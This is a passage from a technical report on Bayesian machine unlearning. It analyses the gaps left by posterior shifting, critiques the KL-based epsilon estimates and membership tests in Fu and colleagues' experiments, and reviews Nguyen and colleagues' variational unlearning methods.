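Small deletions from large models are also uneven. One example in a linear regression affects the precision in only one direction, whatever the number of parameters. With $d$ independent Gaussian features of equal variance, and with $m$ and $d$ both far below $N$, the average gap after a random deletion is about

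$$\frac{m\,d\,(m+d)}{4N^2}$$

When $m$ is much larger than $d$, this reduces to $dr^2/4$. If one of 10,000 examples is deleted from a model with 100 parameters, it is about 100 times $dr^2/4$, but still only 0.000025 nats.

The prior reduces the gap in directions where it supplies much of the precision, because deleting data there removes a smaller share of the total. The prior in Fu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments has a precision of 100 for each weight. In a direction where each of the 50,000 images adds 0.002, the data supply half of the total precision, so deleting a tenth of the images removes only 5% of it. The gap in that direction falls from 0.0027 to 0.00065 nats. If each image adds 0.0001, the gap falls to about 0.000006 nats. Neural networks have many poorly determined directions like these, so the figure of 2,700 nats for a million well-determined parameters can greatly overstate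 the gap for a real network of that size.

### Correlations and error bars

Uneven losses of precision can also change how parameters depend on one another. Suppose someone weighs two objects separately 450 times each and together 100 times, with the same noise variance throughout. The joint weighings create a correlation of −0.18 between the two estimates, because for a given total, if one object is heavier than estimated, the other must be lighter. Deleting the joint weighings should remove this correlation, but a shift preserves it. The gap between the shifted and retrained posteriors is 0.030 nats, compared with 0.005 if the deletion had reduced the precision by 10% in every direction.

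Rawat and colleagues trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 50 units on 300 noisy points from a sine wave, then deleted the 200 points in the middle. Retraining on the two remaining clusters moved the predicted curve in the middle and widened the error bars there. In a model whose predictions are linear in its parameters, a shift could move the curve but would leave every error bar the same width. A neural network's predictions are not linear in its parameters, so a shift can change the error bars somewhat, but it has no mechanism for widening them where data are missing.

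### Skewness and the choice of coordinates

With little data, posteriors are often skewed. Suppose a machine fails 20 times in 1000 hours, and the prior for its failure rate per hour is flat. The posterior is a gamma distribution with a mean of 0.021 and a long right tail. If we delete 100 hours that contain ten of the failures, the mean should fall to 0.012 and the skewness rise from 0.44 to 0.60.

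A shift to the left would give some probability to negative failure rates, which have zero probability under the retained-data posterior. The KL divergence would then be infinite, because the processed posterior is its first argument. A shift to the right would move the distribution further from its target. The divergence is therefore smallest with no shift, at 2.03 nats. The influence function would still move every sample left by 0.0076, giving about one sample in 20,000 a negative failure rate.

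A shift works much better if the model uses the logarithm of the failure rate as its parameter. It then multiplies every rate by the same factor, so no rate can become negative, and the best shift leaves a KL divergence of only 0.087 nats. The choice of parameter affects which distributions a shift can reach, although it does not change the KL divergence between any two given distributions. The gap therefore depends partly on how the modeller chose to write the parameters.

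Even in good coordinates, some differences in shape remain. Chang and colleagues point out that affine transformations, which can stretch a distribution as well as shift it, cannot capture skewness or heavy tails. A shift alone is even more limited. Skewness usually matters less, though, as data accumulate and the posterior approaches a Gaussian.

### Several modes

Differences between modes need not fade as the dataset grows. Suppose the full-data posterior has two equally narrow peaks, each with half of the probability. After deletion, the peaks should stay in place but hold 0.9 and 0.1 of the probability. This could happen if each of 100 deleted examples were only 2.2% more likely under the parameters at one peak than at the other. Neither peak needs to move, so the best shift is zero and the gap is

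$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}=0.51\text{ nats}$$

An attacker who receives one sample would guess correctly 70% of the time. A larger $N$ makes the peaks narrower but doesn't change this rate as long as their weights stay the same. If retraining would leave the second peak with only a millionth of the probability, the KL divergence is 6.2 nats.

A second local minimiser, near the shift that moves one peak onto the position of the other, appears only when one peak holds more than half of the full-data probability. With equal weights there is none, because such a shift would carry the other peak away from both positions. If the heavier peak has weight $w$, the second minimiser is close to $w$ times the distance between the peaks. Suppose the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and deletion should reverse them. A zero shift leaves a divergence of 1.76 nats. The second minimiser moves the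 heavy peak 90% of the way to the other position, where any further shift would add as much divergence from the light peak as it removed from the heavy one. If the peaks are 2 apart and each has a variance of 0.001, this leaves about 180 nats. An optimiser that started near this point could settle there, although a zero shift would be far better. The distant shift becomes the better choice only if the light peak has almost no weight, as in the earlier example where it held one millionth of the probability.

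Deletion can also remove a mode. Nguyen and colleagues constructed a posterior that is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred on 0 and 2, and chose the deleted data so that only the Gaussian at 0 should remain. The best shift moves the whole mixture left by 1, so that its mean is 0, and reduces the KL divergence from 0.66 to 0.16 nats. The processed posterior has a variance of 2 instead of 1, so here it is too wide rather than too narrow. Nguyen and colleagues' own two methods can also change the width, and both came close to the correct Gaussian.

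The posterior of a real model can have many modes. Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2019) describe the posterior of a logistic regression on ovarian data, with 3075 parameters, as highly multimodal, and show density plots from it in *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling*.

### Interchangeable labels

In some models, each mode of the posterior needs a different shift. Fu and colleagues' Gaussian mixture model has four cluster centres, all with the same prior and share of the points. The labels are arbitrary, so exchanging centres 1 and 2 leaves the likelihood unchanged. If the data form four clear clusters, the posterior has 4! = 24 modes, one for each way of assigning the labels, which statisticians call label switching.

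Deleting some points from one cluster should move its centre by a vector $v$. In modes where this cluster has label 1, only the first centre should move, and in modes where it has label 2, only the second should. But the same shift applies to all 24 modes. If the clusters are of equal size and the deletion is small, the best nearby shift moves every centre by about $v/4$, which is too little for the affected centre and moves the other three when they should stay still. This shift reduces the divergence due to location by only about a quarter.

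In practice the algorithm can do much better than this, because the sampler is unlikely to explore the whole posterior. Fu and colleagues ran 4000 training steps, and with well-separated clusters a run of this length will almost certainly stay in one labelling, which is a single mode of the posterior. The influence function then averages over that mode alone and gives the shift that suits it. The theorems assume samples from the exact posterior, which covers all 24 modes equally, and in this model a sampler that came closer to doing so would make the shift less effective.

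Neural networks have the same symmetry, since exchanging two hidden units and their connections doesn't change any prediction. In networks with the tanh activation function, like the one in Rawat and colleagues' example, reversing the sign of all the weights into and out of a hidden unit doesn't change the predictions either. If the prior is symmetric around zero, the exact posterior gives both versions equal probability, and their gradients cancel in the average. The influence function is then zero for all these weights, so in a network with one hidden layer it can change only the constant added to the output. The algorithm can remove more of the data's influence only if the sampler explores just a small part of the posterior.

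In a mixture model, the problem can be avoided by fixing an order for the centres, or by measuring the divergence only for quantities that don't depend on the labels. The second option also prevents a misleadingly large divergence when the processed and retrained runs find the same clusters but label them differently.

### How much the deleted data had taught the model

Nguyen and colleagues tested how the choice of deleted data affects the difficulty of unlearning. They used a classifier for two interlocking, moon-shaped groups of points and approximated the posterior over 20 parameters with a Gaussian. For each deletion, they calculated how much the deleted data had reduced the entropy (uncertainty) of the parameters, given the retained data. This reduction measures how much the model had learned from the deleted data.

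Their unlearning methods are variational and do not use shifts, but the same numbers give a lower limit on the gap that a shift would leave. For Gaussian posteriors, the entropy reduction $I$ equals $-\tfrac12\sum\ln(1-\lambda_i)$, which is the first part of the formula for the gap. The gap is smallest if all $d$ directions lose the same share of precision, so

$$\text{gap}\ \ge\ I-\frac d2\Big(1-e^{-2I/d}\Big)$$

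| Deleted data | Number of points | Entropy reduction (nats) | Smallest possible gap after a shift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random points | 20 | 0.27 | 0.004 |
| Part of one class | 30 | 1.59 | 0.12 |
| Most of one class | 40 | 2.06 | 0.20 |
| All of one class | 50 | 3.86 | 0.66 |

When Nguyen and colleagues deleted points at random, both of their methods performed reasonably well. When they deleted part or most of a class, one method needed careful tuning to avoid ruining the classifier, while the other worked without it. When they deleted the whole class, neither did well. The number of deleted points rises with the entropy reduction, so the experiment does not fully separate their effects. But between the first two cases, the number of points rises by half while the entropy reduction rises almost sixfold, which suggests that the choice of points matters more than their number.

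Nguyen and colleagues expect informative deletions to be uncommon in practice, because deletion requests usually cover little data and real datasets contain a lot of redundancy. In a second experiment, they randomly deleted 412 of 1372 banknote records from a five-parameter logistic regression. Even before any unlearning, the model's predictions differed from those of a retrained model by an average of only about 0.001 nats. Under the Gaussian formulas, the average divergence between the two parameter distributions would be about 0.9 nats, and the best shift would reduce it to 0.14. The divergence between predictions cannot exceed the divergence between parameters, by the data-processing inequality, and here it is far smaller. Someone who sees only a few of the model's predictions would therefore be much less likely to detect the gap than someone with samples of its parameters.

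## What did the experiments on posterior shifting find?

The theorems don't give the size of ε for a neural network, so experiments have to test whether shifting removes data from a real model. Fu and colleagues reported the first tests in their 2022 paper, using a small mixture model and two image classifiers. After shifting, the classifiers behaved more like retrained ones, but the estimates of ε hardly changed.

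### The mixture model

The first task was to find the centres of four clusters among 2000 points in the plane. Fu and colleagues deleted 800 points (40% of the data), 400 from each of two clusters, and plotted samples from the original, shifted and retrained models. The shifted samples lay close to the retrained ones, and processing a deletion was much faster than retraining.

The paper reports no ε for this experiment, although the model has only eight parameters (two coordinates for each centre), few enough for a usable KL estimate. If the clusters were equal in size, each affected cluster kept 100 of its 500 points, so four of the parameters lost 80% of their precision. The Gaussian formulas suggest that the best shift would then leave a KL divergence of about 1.6 nats, and that the shifted samples of those centres would be less than half as spread out as they should be. The plot is good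 evidence that the centres moved to the right place, but it provides little evidence about ε.

### The image classifiers

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs, and Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. Both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the Fashion-MNIST network had one more fully connected layer but was much smaller. Both are small models. In 2021, Fu and colleagues trained a similar Fashion-MNIST network with Langevin sampling in 39 seconds.

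Fu and colleagues trained each network with two samplers: stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), the method of Welling and Teh, and stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), which adds momentum. They then deleted images from a single class in batches of 64. They deleted either 3000 randomly chosen images or all of the class's 5000 images on CIFAR-10, and either 4000 or all 6000 on Fashion-MNIST. They repeated every experiment five times.

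They compared the shifted model with one retrained on the retained data and with an alternative that takes less computation, which they call "importance sampling". This alternative runs the sampler on the retained data for another 1000 steps after each deleted batch, so "continued sampling" is a clearer name. It is different from the reweighting of samples described earlier.

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for SGLD. Membership accuracy is the share of deleted images that an attack identifies as training data.

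| CIFAR-10 with SGLD | Original | Continued sampling | Shifted | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3000 images deleted** | | | | |
| Error on deleted data | 18.9% | 28.7% | 31.1% | 46.7% |
| Error on retained data | 21.7% | 21.8% | 21.6% | 20.5% |
| Error on test data | 31.2% | 31.8% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| Membership accuracy | 80.1% | 72.3% | 69.2% | 51.9% |
| Estimated ε (thousand nats) | 4,079.51 | 4,228.11 | 4,070.59 | 0 |
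| **Whole class (5000) deleted** | | | | |
| Error on deleted data | 19.1% | 54.1% | 74.0% | 100% |
| Error on retained data | 21.8% | 21.2% | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| Error on test data | 31.2% | 33.3% | 34.8% | 36.3% |
| Membership accuracy | 80.6% | 46.5% | 26.6% | 0% |
| Estimated ε (thousand nats) | 4,173.23 | 4,342.04 | 4,151.34 | 0 |

### How the models' behaviour changed

With 3000 images deleted, shifting raised the error on them from 18.9% to 31.1%, which is 44% of the way to the retrained model's 46.7%. With the whole class deleted, it raised the error 68% of the way to the retrained model's. The error on retained data fell slightly in both cases, so shifting did no visible damage to the rest of the model. Test error rose after the whole class was deleted, as it should, because a tenth of the test images belong to that class and the retrained model gets all of them wrong.

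The results with SGHMC were similar, at 43% and 62% of the distance. On Fashion-MNIST, the match to retraining was much closer. With SGLD, the error on 4000 deleted images rose from 17.4% to 35.8%, compared with 37.6% after retraining, and the error on a whole deleted class rose from 17.1% to 98.1%.

The truncated Hessian recursion described earlier may help explain the shortfall on CIFAR-10. With the 2022 settings, it recovers only 41% of the shift in a direction with an average curvature of 0.1 per example. Truncation cannot be the whole explanation, because the Fashion-MNIST settings recover even less at the same curvatures.

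Fu and colleagues also compared models' predictions by adding up, for each image, the absolute differences between two models' predicted probabilities for the ten classes. The total can range from 0 to 2. On the 3000 deleted CIFAR-10 images, the average difference from the retrained SGLD model fell from 0.50 to 0.35, and for the whole class it fell from 1.42 to 0.67. On the retained images of the first case, it fell only from 0.18 to 0.17. Part of these differences may have nothing to do with deletion, because two retrained models would also disagree to some extent, but the paper does not report by how much.

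All of these measures could change because the model forgets particular images or because it becomes less likely to predict their class for any image. Retraining without most of a class has both effects. Fu and colleagues show example test images on which the model's confidence in the deleted class falls steadily as deletion proceeds, so the second effect is present. Measuring the error on test images from the same class would help separate the two effects, but the published tables give only the error on the whole test set.

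### The membership test

A membership inference attack predicts whether an example was in a model's training set. The attack in these experiments uses only the model's confidence in the correct label, and classifies an image as training data if that confidence is above a threshold. Fu and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated the retained images from the test images, then applied it to the deleted images.

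All the deleted images count as members, so an attack that classified every image as a member would score 100% on the resulting "accuracy", and a score of 50% does not mean guessing. The retrained model was not trained on the deleted images, so its 51.9% is the attack's false-alarm rate on them. The original model is 28 points above that rate and the shifted model 17, so shifting removed 39% of the excess. When the whole class is missing from training, the retrained model has almost no confidence in that label, and the attack never classifies the deleted images as members. The test therefore also depends on how readily the model predicts the class.

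The goal is to match the retrained model, and *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) applies this standard to membership tests. Fu and colleagues instead treat a lower attack score as better, and their Fashion-MNIST results show why this is a mistake. With 4000 deletions under SGLD, the attack scored 10.9% on the original model, 10.4% on the shifted model and 16.1% on the retrained model. Their table marks the shifted model's score as the best, although it is the furthest from the retrained model's.

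These three scores have standard deviations of 8.0, 2.3 and 5.8 points, so their order may be due to chance. On Fashion-MNIST, the original model's error was 13.5% on retained data and 14.7% on test data. Because the errors on seen and unseen images were so close, the attack's best threshold depends largely on chance. The test is more informative on CIFAR-10, where the two errors were 21.7% and 31.2%.

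The attack is still weak, and Grimes, Abidi and colleagues (2024) criticise the unlearning literature for often relying on rudimentary membership attacks. Output tests can also miss what remains inside a network. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) found that several unlearning methods performed poorly when judged by a network's internal representations, and that judging them by its outputs gave a different result. The CIFAR-10 results support only the conclusion that shifting moved the outputs a substantial part of the way towards those of a retrained network, and that this weakened a simple attack.

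### How the experiments estimated epsilon

The processed and retrained posteriors of a network have no formula, so Fu and colleagues had to estimate the KL divergence from samples. Their "knowledge removal estimator" averages over $M$ random seeds:

$$\hat\varepsilon_M=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p_S^{-S'}\,\big\|\,\hat p_{S\setminus S'}\ \big|\ \omega_j\big)$$

Each term compares the two distributions for one fixed seed $\omega_j$. The overall posterior is a mixture over seeds, and the KL divergence between two mixtures is at most the average divergence between their matching parts. The estimator therefore approximates an upper bound on ε, which can be very loose. For example, if every run, processed or retrained, ends at A or B with equal probability, the overall distributions are identical and ε is zero. But a seed that sends the processed run to A and the retrained run to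 B gives an infinite divergence.

In practice, the "seed" was a pretrained network. Before Bayesian training, Fu and colleagues trained an ordinary network on a related dataset, either CIFAR-100 or MNIST's handwritten digits, and started both the original and retrained models from the same copy of that network.

For each seed they drew 100 samples from each distribution and applied a nearest-neighbour method from Wang, Kulkarni and Verdú (2009), *Divergence estimation for multidimensional densities via κ-nearest-neighbor distances*. The idea is to measure density by crowding. If a sample's $k$th nearest neighbour is at distance $\rho$, then a ball of that radius contains about $k$ samples, so the density there is roughly proportional to $1/\rho^d$ in $d$ dimensions. Let $\rho_i$ be the distance from processed sample $i$ to its $k$th nearest neighbour among the other processed samples, and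 $\nu_i$ the distance to its $k$th nearest retrained sample. As Zhao and Lai (2020) explain in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, replacing both densities in the KL formula with these estimates gives, for $n$ samples of each kind,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac dn\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{\nu_i}{\rho_i}+\ln\frac{n}{n-1}$$

With $n=100$, the last term is 0.01, so the estimate is nearly equal to the number of parameters times the average logarithm of a ratio of distances. Çadırcı and Singull (2026) explain in *A New Estimator of Kullback-Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* that similar distributions have similar neighbour distances, so the ratio is close to 1 and the estimate is small.

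### Why 100 samples are too few

The estimator converges to the true KL divergence as the number of independent samples $n$ grows, under conditions on the smoothness and tails of the densities. In high dimensions, the convergence is extremely slow. For smooth densities with Gaussian-like tails in $d$ dimensions, Zhao and Lai show that the bias is at most of order $n^{-2/(d+2)}\ln n$. With $d = 700{,}000$ parameters, halving the first factor would take $2^{350{,}001}$ times as many samples. They also prove that no other method can do much better in the worst case. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) notes that KL estimators typically need a sample size that grows exponentially with the dimension.

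In the earlier example with a million Gaussian parameters, the estimate is ten times the true divergence. The processed posterior has the right centre but a variance 10% too small, and the true divergence is about 2,700 nats. In so many dimensions, nearly all distances between independent samples are close to a typical value, which is $\sqrt{1.8d}$ retrained standard deviations between two processed samples and $\sqrt{1.9d}$ between a processed and a retrained one. The estimator therefore returns about 27,000 nats. If the variance were 10% too large instead, the true divergence would be about 2,300 nats and the estimate about −23,000, although a KL divergence cannot be negative.

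### What four million nats measure

Based on the published layer sizes, the CIFAR-10 network has 725,962 parameters if its convolutions use no padding. The original model's 4,079,510 nats are then 5.62 nats per parameter. Since $e^{5.62}$ is about 276, a typical sample from the original run was 276 times as far from its nearest retrained samples as from its nearest neighbours in its own run. With padding, the network would have 1,684,426 parameters and the ratio would be 11. In both cases, the original and retrained samples form two tight clusters that are far apart.

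Two training runs can end far apart even if they use exactly the same data, because each adds its own random noise. The published step sizes allow a rough check of how much this matters, which is not in the paper. Suppose that two runs start from the same pretrained network and draw their noise independently, and that the 100 samples are consecutive steps of the sampler. Ignoring the gradients, the distance between the runs comes from all the noise that both have accumulated, while the distance between neighbouring samples comes from the noise of a single step. If $\eta_t$ is the step size and $T$ the last step, then

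$$\frac{\nu}{\rho}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\sum_t\eta_t}{\eta_T}}$$

where the sum covers the steps with noise. For CIFAR-10 this ratio is between 200 and 245, depending on whether the step count restarts when the noise begins. The estimator would then return 3.8 to 4.0 million nats for two runs on identical data, compared with the reported 4.08 million. For Fashion-MNIST, whose network has 61,706 parameters if the images were enlarged to 32 by 32 pixels as in 2021, the same calculation gives about 0.32 million nats. The reported value with 4000 deletions under SGLD is 0.35 million.

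Most of the reported ε could therefore be the ordinary difference between any two training runs. One could test this by retraining twice on the same retained data, with different noise, and estimating the divergence between the results. The zeros in the "Retrained" column do not provide this comparison, because they are the divergence of a distribution from itself.

The figures don't establish whether shifting worked, because the estimator is unreliable in this setting and training noise probably dominates its estimates. If the figures were true KL divergences, shifting would have failed completely, since at four million nats the earlier bounds place no limit on an attacker's success.

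### A fall of 0.2%

Shifting reduced the estimated divergence for 3000 CIFAR-10 images from 4,079.51 to 4,070.59 thousand nats, or by 0.2%. Changes in the estimate look small because its formula takes a logarithm. Halving the distance between the two clusters would lower the estimate by only 12%, but for two Gaussians of equal shape it would remove three quarters of the true divergence. The reported fall is 0.0123 nats per parameter. If the processed samples are exact shifted copies, the distances among them stay the same, so this fall means the processed cluster moved 1.2% closer to the retrained one. For the whole class, the estimate fell by 0.5%, which on the same assumption means the cluster moved 3.0% closer.

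The two CIFAR-10 falls under SGLD are several times larger than the standard deviations over the five repeats, which are about 2 thousand nats. On Fashion-MNIST, all four differences are within one standard deviation. With 4000 deletions under SGLD, for example, the estimate fell from 351.00 to 350.30 thousand nats, with a standard deviation of nearly 5 thousand. Still, the same calculation gives movements of 1.1% and 1.4% for the partial deletions and 3.4% and 3.2% for the whole class, close to the CIFAR-10 values. This consistency suggests that shifting moves the samples in the right direction. It doesn't show how much of the distance due to the deleted data was removed, because the training noise makes it unclear how large that distance was.

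Shifting lowered the estimated ε by between 0.2% and 0.6% in seven of the eight settings. The eighth, SGHMC with 3000 CIFAR-10 deletions, has no usable comparison because the conference version of the table from Fu and colleagues gives an estimate of 0.00 for the original model. This is almost certainly a misprint, perhaps copied from the row for the retrained model. A true zero would mean that the original and retrained models were identical, but the original model's error on the deleted images is 18.8% and the retrained model's is 45.8%. It would also mean that shifting raised ε from zero to 4.1 million nats. The same original model has an estimate of 4.2 million nats in the whole-class comparison.

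### Continued sampling raises the estimate

With suitable step sizes and enough time, continued sampling on the retained data should approach the retained-data posterior. Yet it raised the estimated ε in all seven settings, including by 3.6% for 3000 CIFAR-10 images under SGLD. The same runs moved the model's errors towards those of the retrained model, which is further evidence that the estimate does not track removal.

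Training noise could explain this. The 3000 images make 47 batches, so continued sampling adds 47,000 noisy steps, which move the run further from where the retrained one happened to stop. The rough calculation above predicts that the ratio of distances will grow by at least a third, whether the step size stays at its last value or keeps falling. The ratio actually grew by 23%, so the calculation correctly predicts an increase but overestimates it.

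The experiment also shows that the influence of deleted data fades slowly under continued sampling. Training from scratch takes 20,000 steps, but after 47,000 steps on the retained data, the error on the deleted images had risen only to 28.7%, compared with 46.7% for a retrained model. Samples from an exact posterior would not depend on where the run started. Tiny late steps explain much of the slowness. If the step size stays at its last value, all 47,000 steps move the parameters about as far as 330 of the larger steps at the start of training would with the same gradients. Continued sampling might therefore have been a stronger competitor with larger steps, and the published comparison does not show that shifting is better than continued sampling at its best.

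### Later evidence

A brief search of work since 2025 found no independent replication of these experiments, though one may exist. The closest recent paper, *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (2025), tested the alternative method of continuing training with Langevin noise. It measured how many steps a model needed to unlearn a set of examples. The number rose with the examples' average "privacy loss", a measure of how strongly each one had influenced training, and the same pattern appeared without added noise. A fixed 1000 steps per batch, as in the 2022 comparison, could therefore be enough for some deletions and far too few for others.

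## Do more flexible updates close the gap?

Shifting leaves a gap because it cannot change a distribution's shape. Updates that can change the shape close the gap entirely in the measurement example and almost entirely in some others. But most of them start from an approximation to the full-data posterior, and the error in that approximation can be larger than the gap left by shifting.

### Unlearning as projection

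Let $\mathcal Q$ be the family of distributions that an unlearning algorithm is able to produce. The best it can do is the member closest to the retained-data posterior $p_{S\setminus S'}$:

$$q^*=\arg\min_{q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\big\|\,p_{S\setminus S'}\big)$$

This is a projection, like finding the nearest point on a plane. Montcho and colleagues proved that division is the ideal deletion rule, and they show that approximate Bayesian deletion is such a projection for any family $\mathcal Q$. For the shifting algorithm, $\mathcal Q$ contains only shifted copies of the full-data posterior $p_S$.

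A larger family that includes all the shifted copies cannot leave a larger gap. In the measurement example, if the algorithm can also stretch the distribution, $\mathcal Q$ contains every Gaussian, including the retained-data posterior, so the gap falls from 0.0027 nats to zero.

However, many families of distributions used in practice do not include shifted copies of the learned posterior. Factored Gaussians, which treat the parameters as independent, are a common example. Suppose two parameters have a correlation of 0.9, and deletion removes a tenth of the precision in every direction. The best shift leaves a KL divergence of 0.005 nats. The best factored Gaussian leaves $-\tfrac12\ln(1-0.9^2)=0.83$ nats, and its standard deviations are less than half the correct ones.

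The comparison can reverse when the posterior has several modes. In the earlier example, where two equal peaks should end with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the best shift leaves a KL divergence of 0.51 nats, while a single Gaussian placed on the heavier peak leaves only $\ln(1/0.9) \approx 0.11$ nats.

### The evidence upper bound

The projection seems to require the retained-data posterior, which is what unlearning is supposed to avoid computing. Nguyen and colleagues get round this with a quantity they call the evidence upper bound:

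$$\mathcal U(q)=\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(S'\mid\theta)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p_S\big)$$

Taking logarithms in the division formula and averaging over $q$ gives

$$\mathcal U(q)=\log p(S'\mid S\setminus S')+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p_{S\setminus S'}\big)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $q$, so minimising $\mathcal U$ also minimises the KL divergence to the retained-data posterior. The calculation uses only the full-data posterior and the deleted data.

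Lowering the first term of $\mathcal U$ makes the deleted data less likely under the model, but the second term penalises any move away from the full-data posterior and so preserves what the model learned from the remaining data. Without such a penalty, the model could end up much worse than a retrained one, which Nguyen and colleagues call catastrophic unlearning. Some earlier methods added a safeguard by hand, but here the penalty and its weight both follow from the KL criterion.

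In the measurement example, for a Gaussian $q$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the bound is

$$\mathcal U=450\mu^2+200\mu+450v-\tfrac12\ln v+\text{constant}$$

The terms in $\mu$ are the objective that the shifting algorithm approximates, and they give the correct mean of −0.2222. The terms in $v$ give the correct variance of 1/900, which a shift cannot produce.

In *Machine Unlearning for Gibbs Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Bermudez, Perlaza and Esnaola (2026) study the same objective for Gibbs algorithms, a more general setting. A Gibbs algorithm draws a model with probability proportional to a reference distribution times $e^{-L/\lambda}$, where $L$ is the average training loss. A Bayesian posterior is the special case in which the loss is the negative log-likelihood and $\lambda=1/N$. Bermudez and colleagues maximise the average loss on the deleted data, minus a KL penalty for moving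 away from the original distribution. They prove that a penalty weight of $(N/m)\lambda$ gives exactly the retrained algorithm. With any other weight, the deleted data keep some influence.

The paper's retrained algorithm uses a larger $\lambda$, by a factor of $N/(N-m)$, so that each retained example has the same weight as before. If a developer instead retrained with $\lambda$ unchanged, each of the 900 retained measurements in the measurement example would count 1000/900 times as much, and the retrained distribution would be as narrow as the original. A shift could then match it perfectly. So part of the geometric gap depends on how one defines retraining.

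### Starting from an approximate posterior

Variational inference provides only a fit $q_S$ to the full-data posterior. Nguyen and colleagues use this fit in place of $p_S$, so their method aims at a stand-in for the retained-data posterior:

$$\tilde p(\theta)\propto\frac{q_S(\theta)}{p(S'\mid\theta)}$$

The fit is least accurate in its tails, where dividing by a tiny likelihood magnifies any error. A spam filter with one parameter $\theta$, the weight of a certain word, shows how bad the result can be. The filter gives an email containing that word a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ of being spam. The fitted posterior is a Gaussian centred on 4.6, where this probability is 99%. Its precision is 7, and 100 spam emails contributed about 1 of that. Deleting those emails should move the centre to 4.43 and lower the precision to 6.

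Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the stand-in's density is

$$-3.5\,(\theta-4.6)^2+100\ln\big(1+e^{-\theta}\big)$$

It has a peak at 4.43, as it should, and another at −9.7, which is about $e^{254}$ times higher and so holds practically all the probability. At −9.7, the filter would give the deleted spam a 0.006% probability of being spam.

The exact full-data posterior would not produce this second peak, because it includes the likelihood of the 100 emails as a factor, and that likelihood is extremely small at −9.7. The Gaussian fit matches the posterior's curvature near 4.6 but falls far too slowly further out, so the division leaves a huge surplus there.

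### Two repairs

Nguyen and colleagues' first repair stops unlearning in the tails. They replace the likelihood of the deleted data with an adjusted version:

$$p_{\text{adj}}(S'\mid\theta)=\begin{cases}p(S'\mid\theta)&\text{if } q_S(\theta)>\lambda\,\max_{\theta'}q_S(\theta')\\[2pt]1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\lambda$ ranges from 0, where the adjustment has no effect, to 1, where no unlearning takes place. In the spam filter, $\lambda=10^{-9}$ limits the division to values of $\theta$ within 6.4 standard deviations of the centre, which removes the false peak and keeps the correct one.

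A suitable threshold depends strongly on the number of parameters. For a Gaussian with $d$ parameters, the density at a typical sample is about $e^{-d/2}$ times the density at the peak. This ratio is about $5\times10^{-5}$ for 20 parameters and $10^{-141}$ for 650. A threshold well above this value turns off unlearning at almost every sample.

The second repair reverses the KL divergence and minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,q)$. This is equivalent to maximising

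$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim q_S}\left[\frac{\log q(\theta)}{p(S'\mid\theta)}\right]$$

The method averages over samples from the original fit, using the same inverse-likelihood weights as importance sampling. In effect, it fits a new distribution to the reweighted samples. Errors in the far tails rarely matter because the samples almost never fall there. In the spam filter, the false peak is 38 standard deviations from the centre, so no practical number of samples would include it. This protection comes from the limited sampling, because an exact minimiser of the reversed divergence would also move to the false peak.

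Limited sampling also restricts how far the distribution can move. For the faulty batch in the measurement example, the leftmost of 1000 samples would typically be at about −0.10, and the reweighted centre would be close to it, less than halfway to −0.2222. Even a million samples would typically reach only −0.15. The evidence upper bound also tends to make the distribution too narrow, while the reversed divergence tends to make it too wide.

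### What the experiments found

The clearest success is the constructed mixture of two Gaussians, where only $\mathcal N(0,1)$ should remain. The best shift ends 0.16 nats from that distribution. Nguyen and colleagues started from a single Gaussian fitted to the mixture. The evidence upper bound gave a mean of 0.060 and a standard deviation of 1.000, and the reversed divergence gave 0.062 and 1.018. Both results are about 0.002 nats from the correct distribution.

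The threshold mattered much more for a cubic curve fitted with factored Gaussians. Before unlearning, the KL divergence to the retrained fit was 0.117 nats. The evidence upper bound reduced it to 0.090 with $\lambda=0.1$ but raised it to 267 with no adjustment. The reversed divergence gave 0.060 with the same adjustment and 0.016 without it.

The largest experiment used records of about two million airline flights, 100,000 of which were to be deleted. The model was a sparse Gaussian process, which describes an unknown function by its values at a few chosen inputs, here 50. All the distributions over these values were Gaussian, so Nguyen and colleagues could calculate the KL divergence exactly. They put the processed distribution first in the divergence, as ε-knowledge removal does. Without unlearning, the divergence was 4344 nats.

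| KL divergence after unlearning (nats) | $\lambda=10^{-11}$ | $\lambda=10^{-13}$ | $\lambda=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence upper bound | 2194 | 1943 | 2630 |
| Reversed divergence | 418 | 367 | 455 |

The reversed divergence removed about 90% of the original value, and the evidence upper bound removed between 39% and 55%. Nguyen and colleagues call this reasonable performance, and it shows that the methods can run on a large dataset. But 367 nats is useless as a privacy guarantee, because at that value the bounds on an attacker's success rule out almost nothing.

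The starting value of 4344 nats is also surprisingly high. If the deleted flights were a random twentieth of the data and the model described the data well, the Gaussian formulas would give only about 1.3 nats before unlearning. Perhaps the flights were unusual, the model fitted poorly, or the two training runs had not fully converged. If the runs had not converged, part of the starting value would not come from deleting the flights.

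The banknote experiment, which deleted 412 random records from the training data of a five-parameter classifier, shows that the choice of distribution family can determine whether unlearning works. With Gaussians, the evidence upper bound gave a useless model at small thresholds, and the reversed divergence did about as well as no unlearning. Both methods worked when Nguyen and colleagues used normalising flows, which pass a simple distribution through learned, invertible transformations and can therefore represent skewed or curved shapes. The flows replaced the Gaussians in both the original fit and the update, so the experiment does not show which change mattered.

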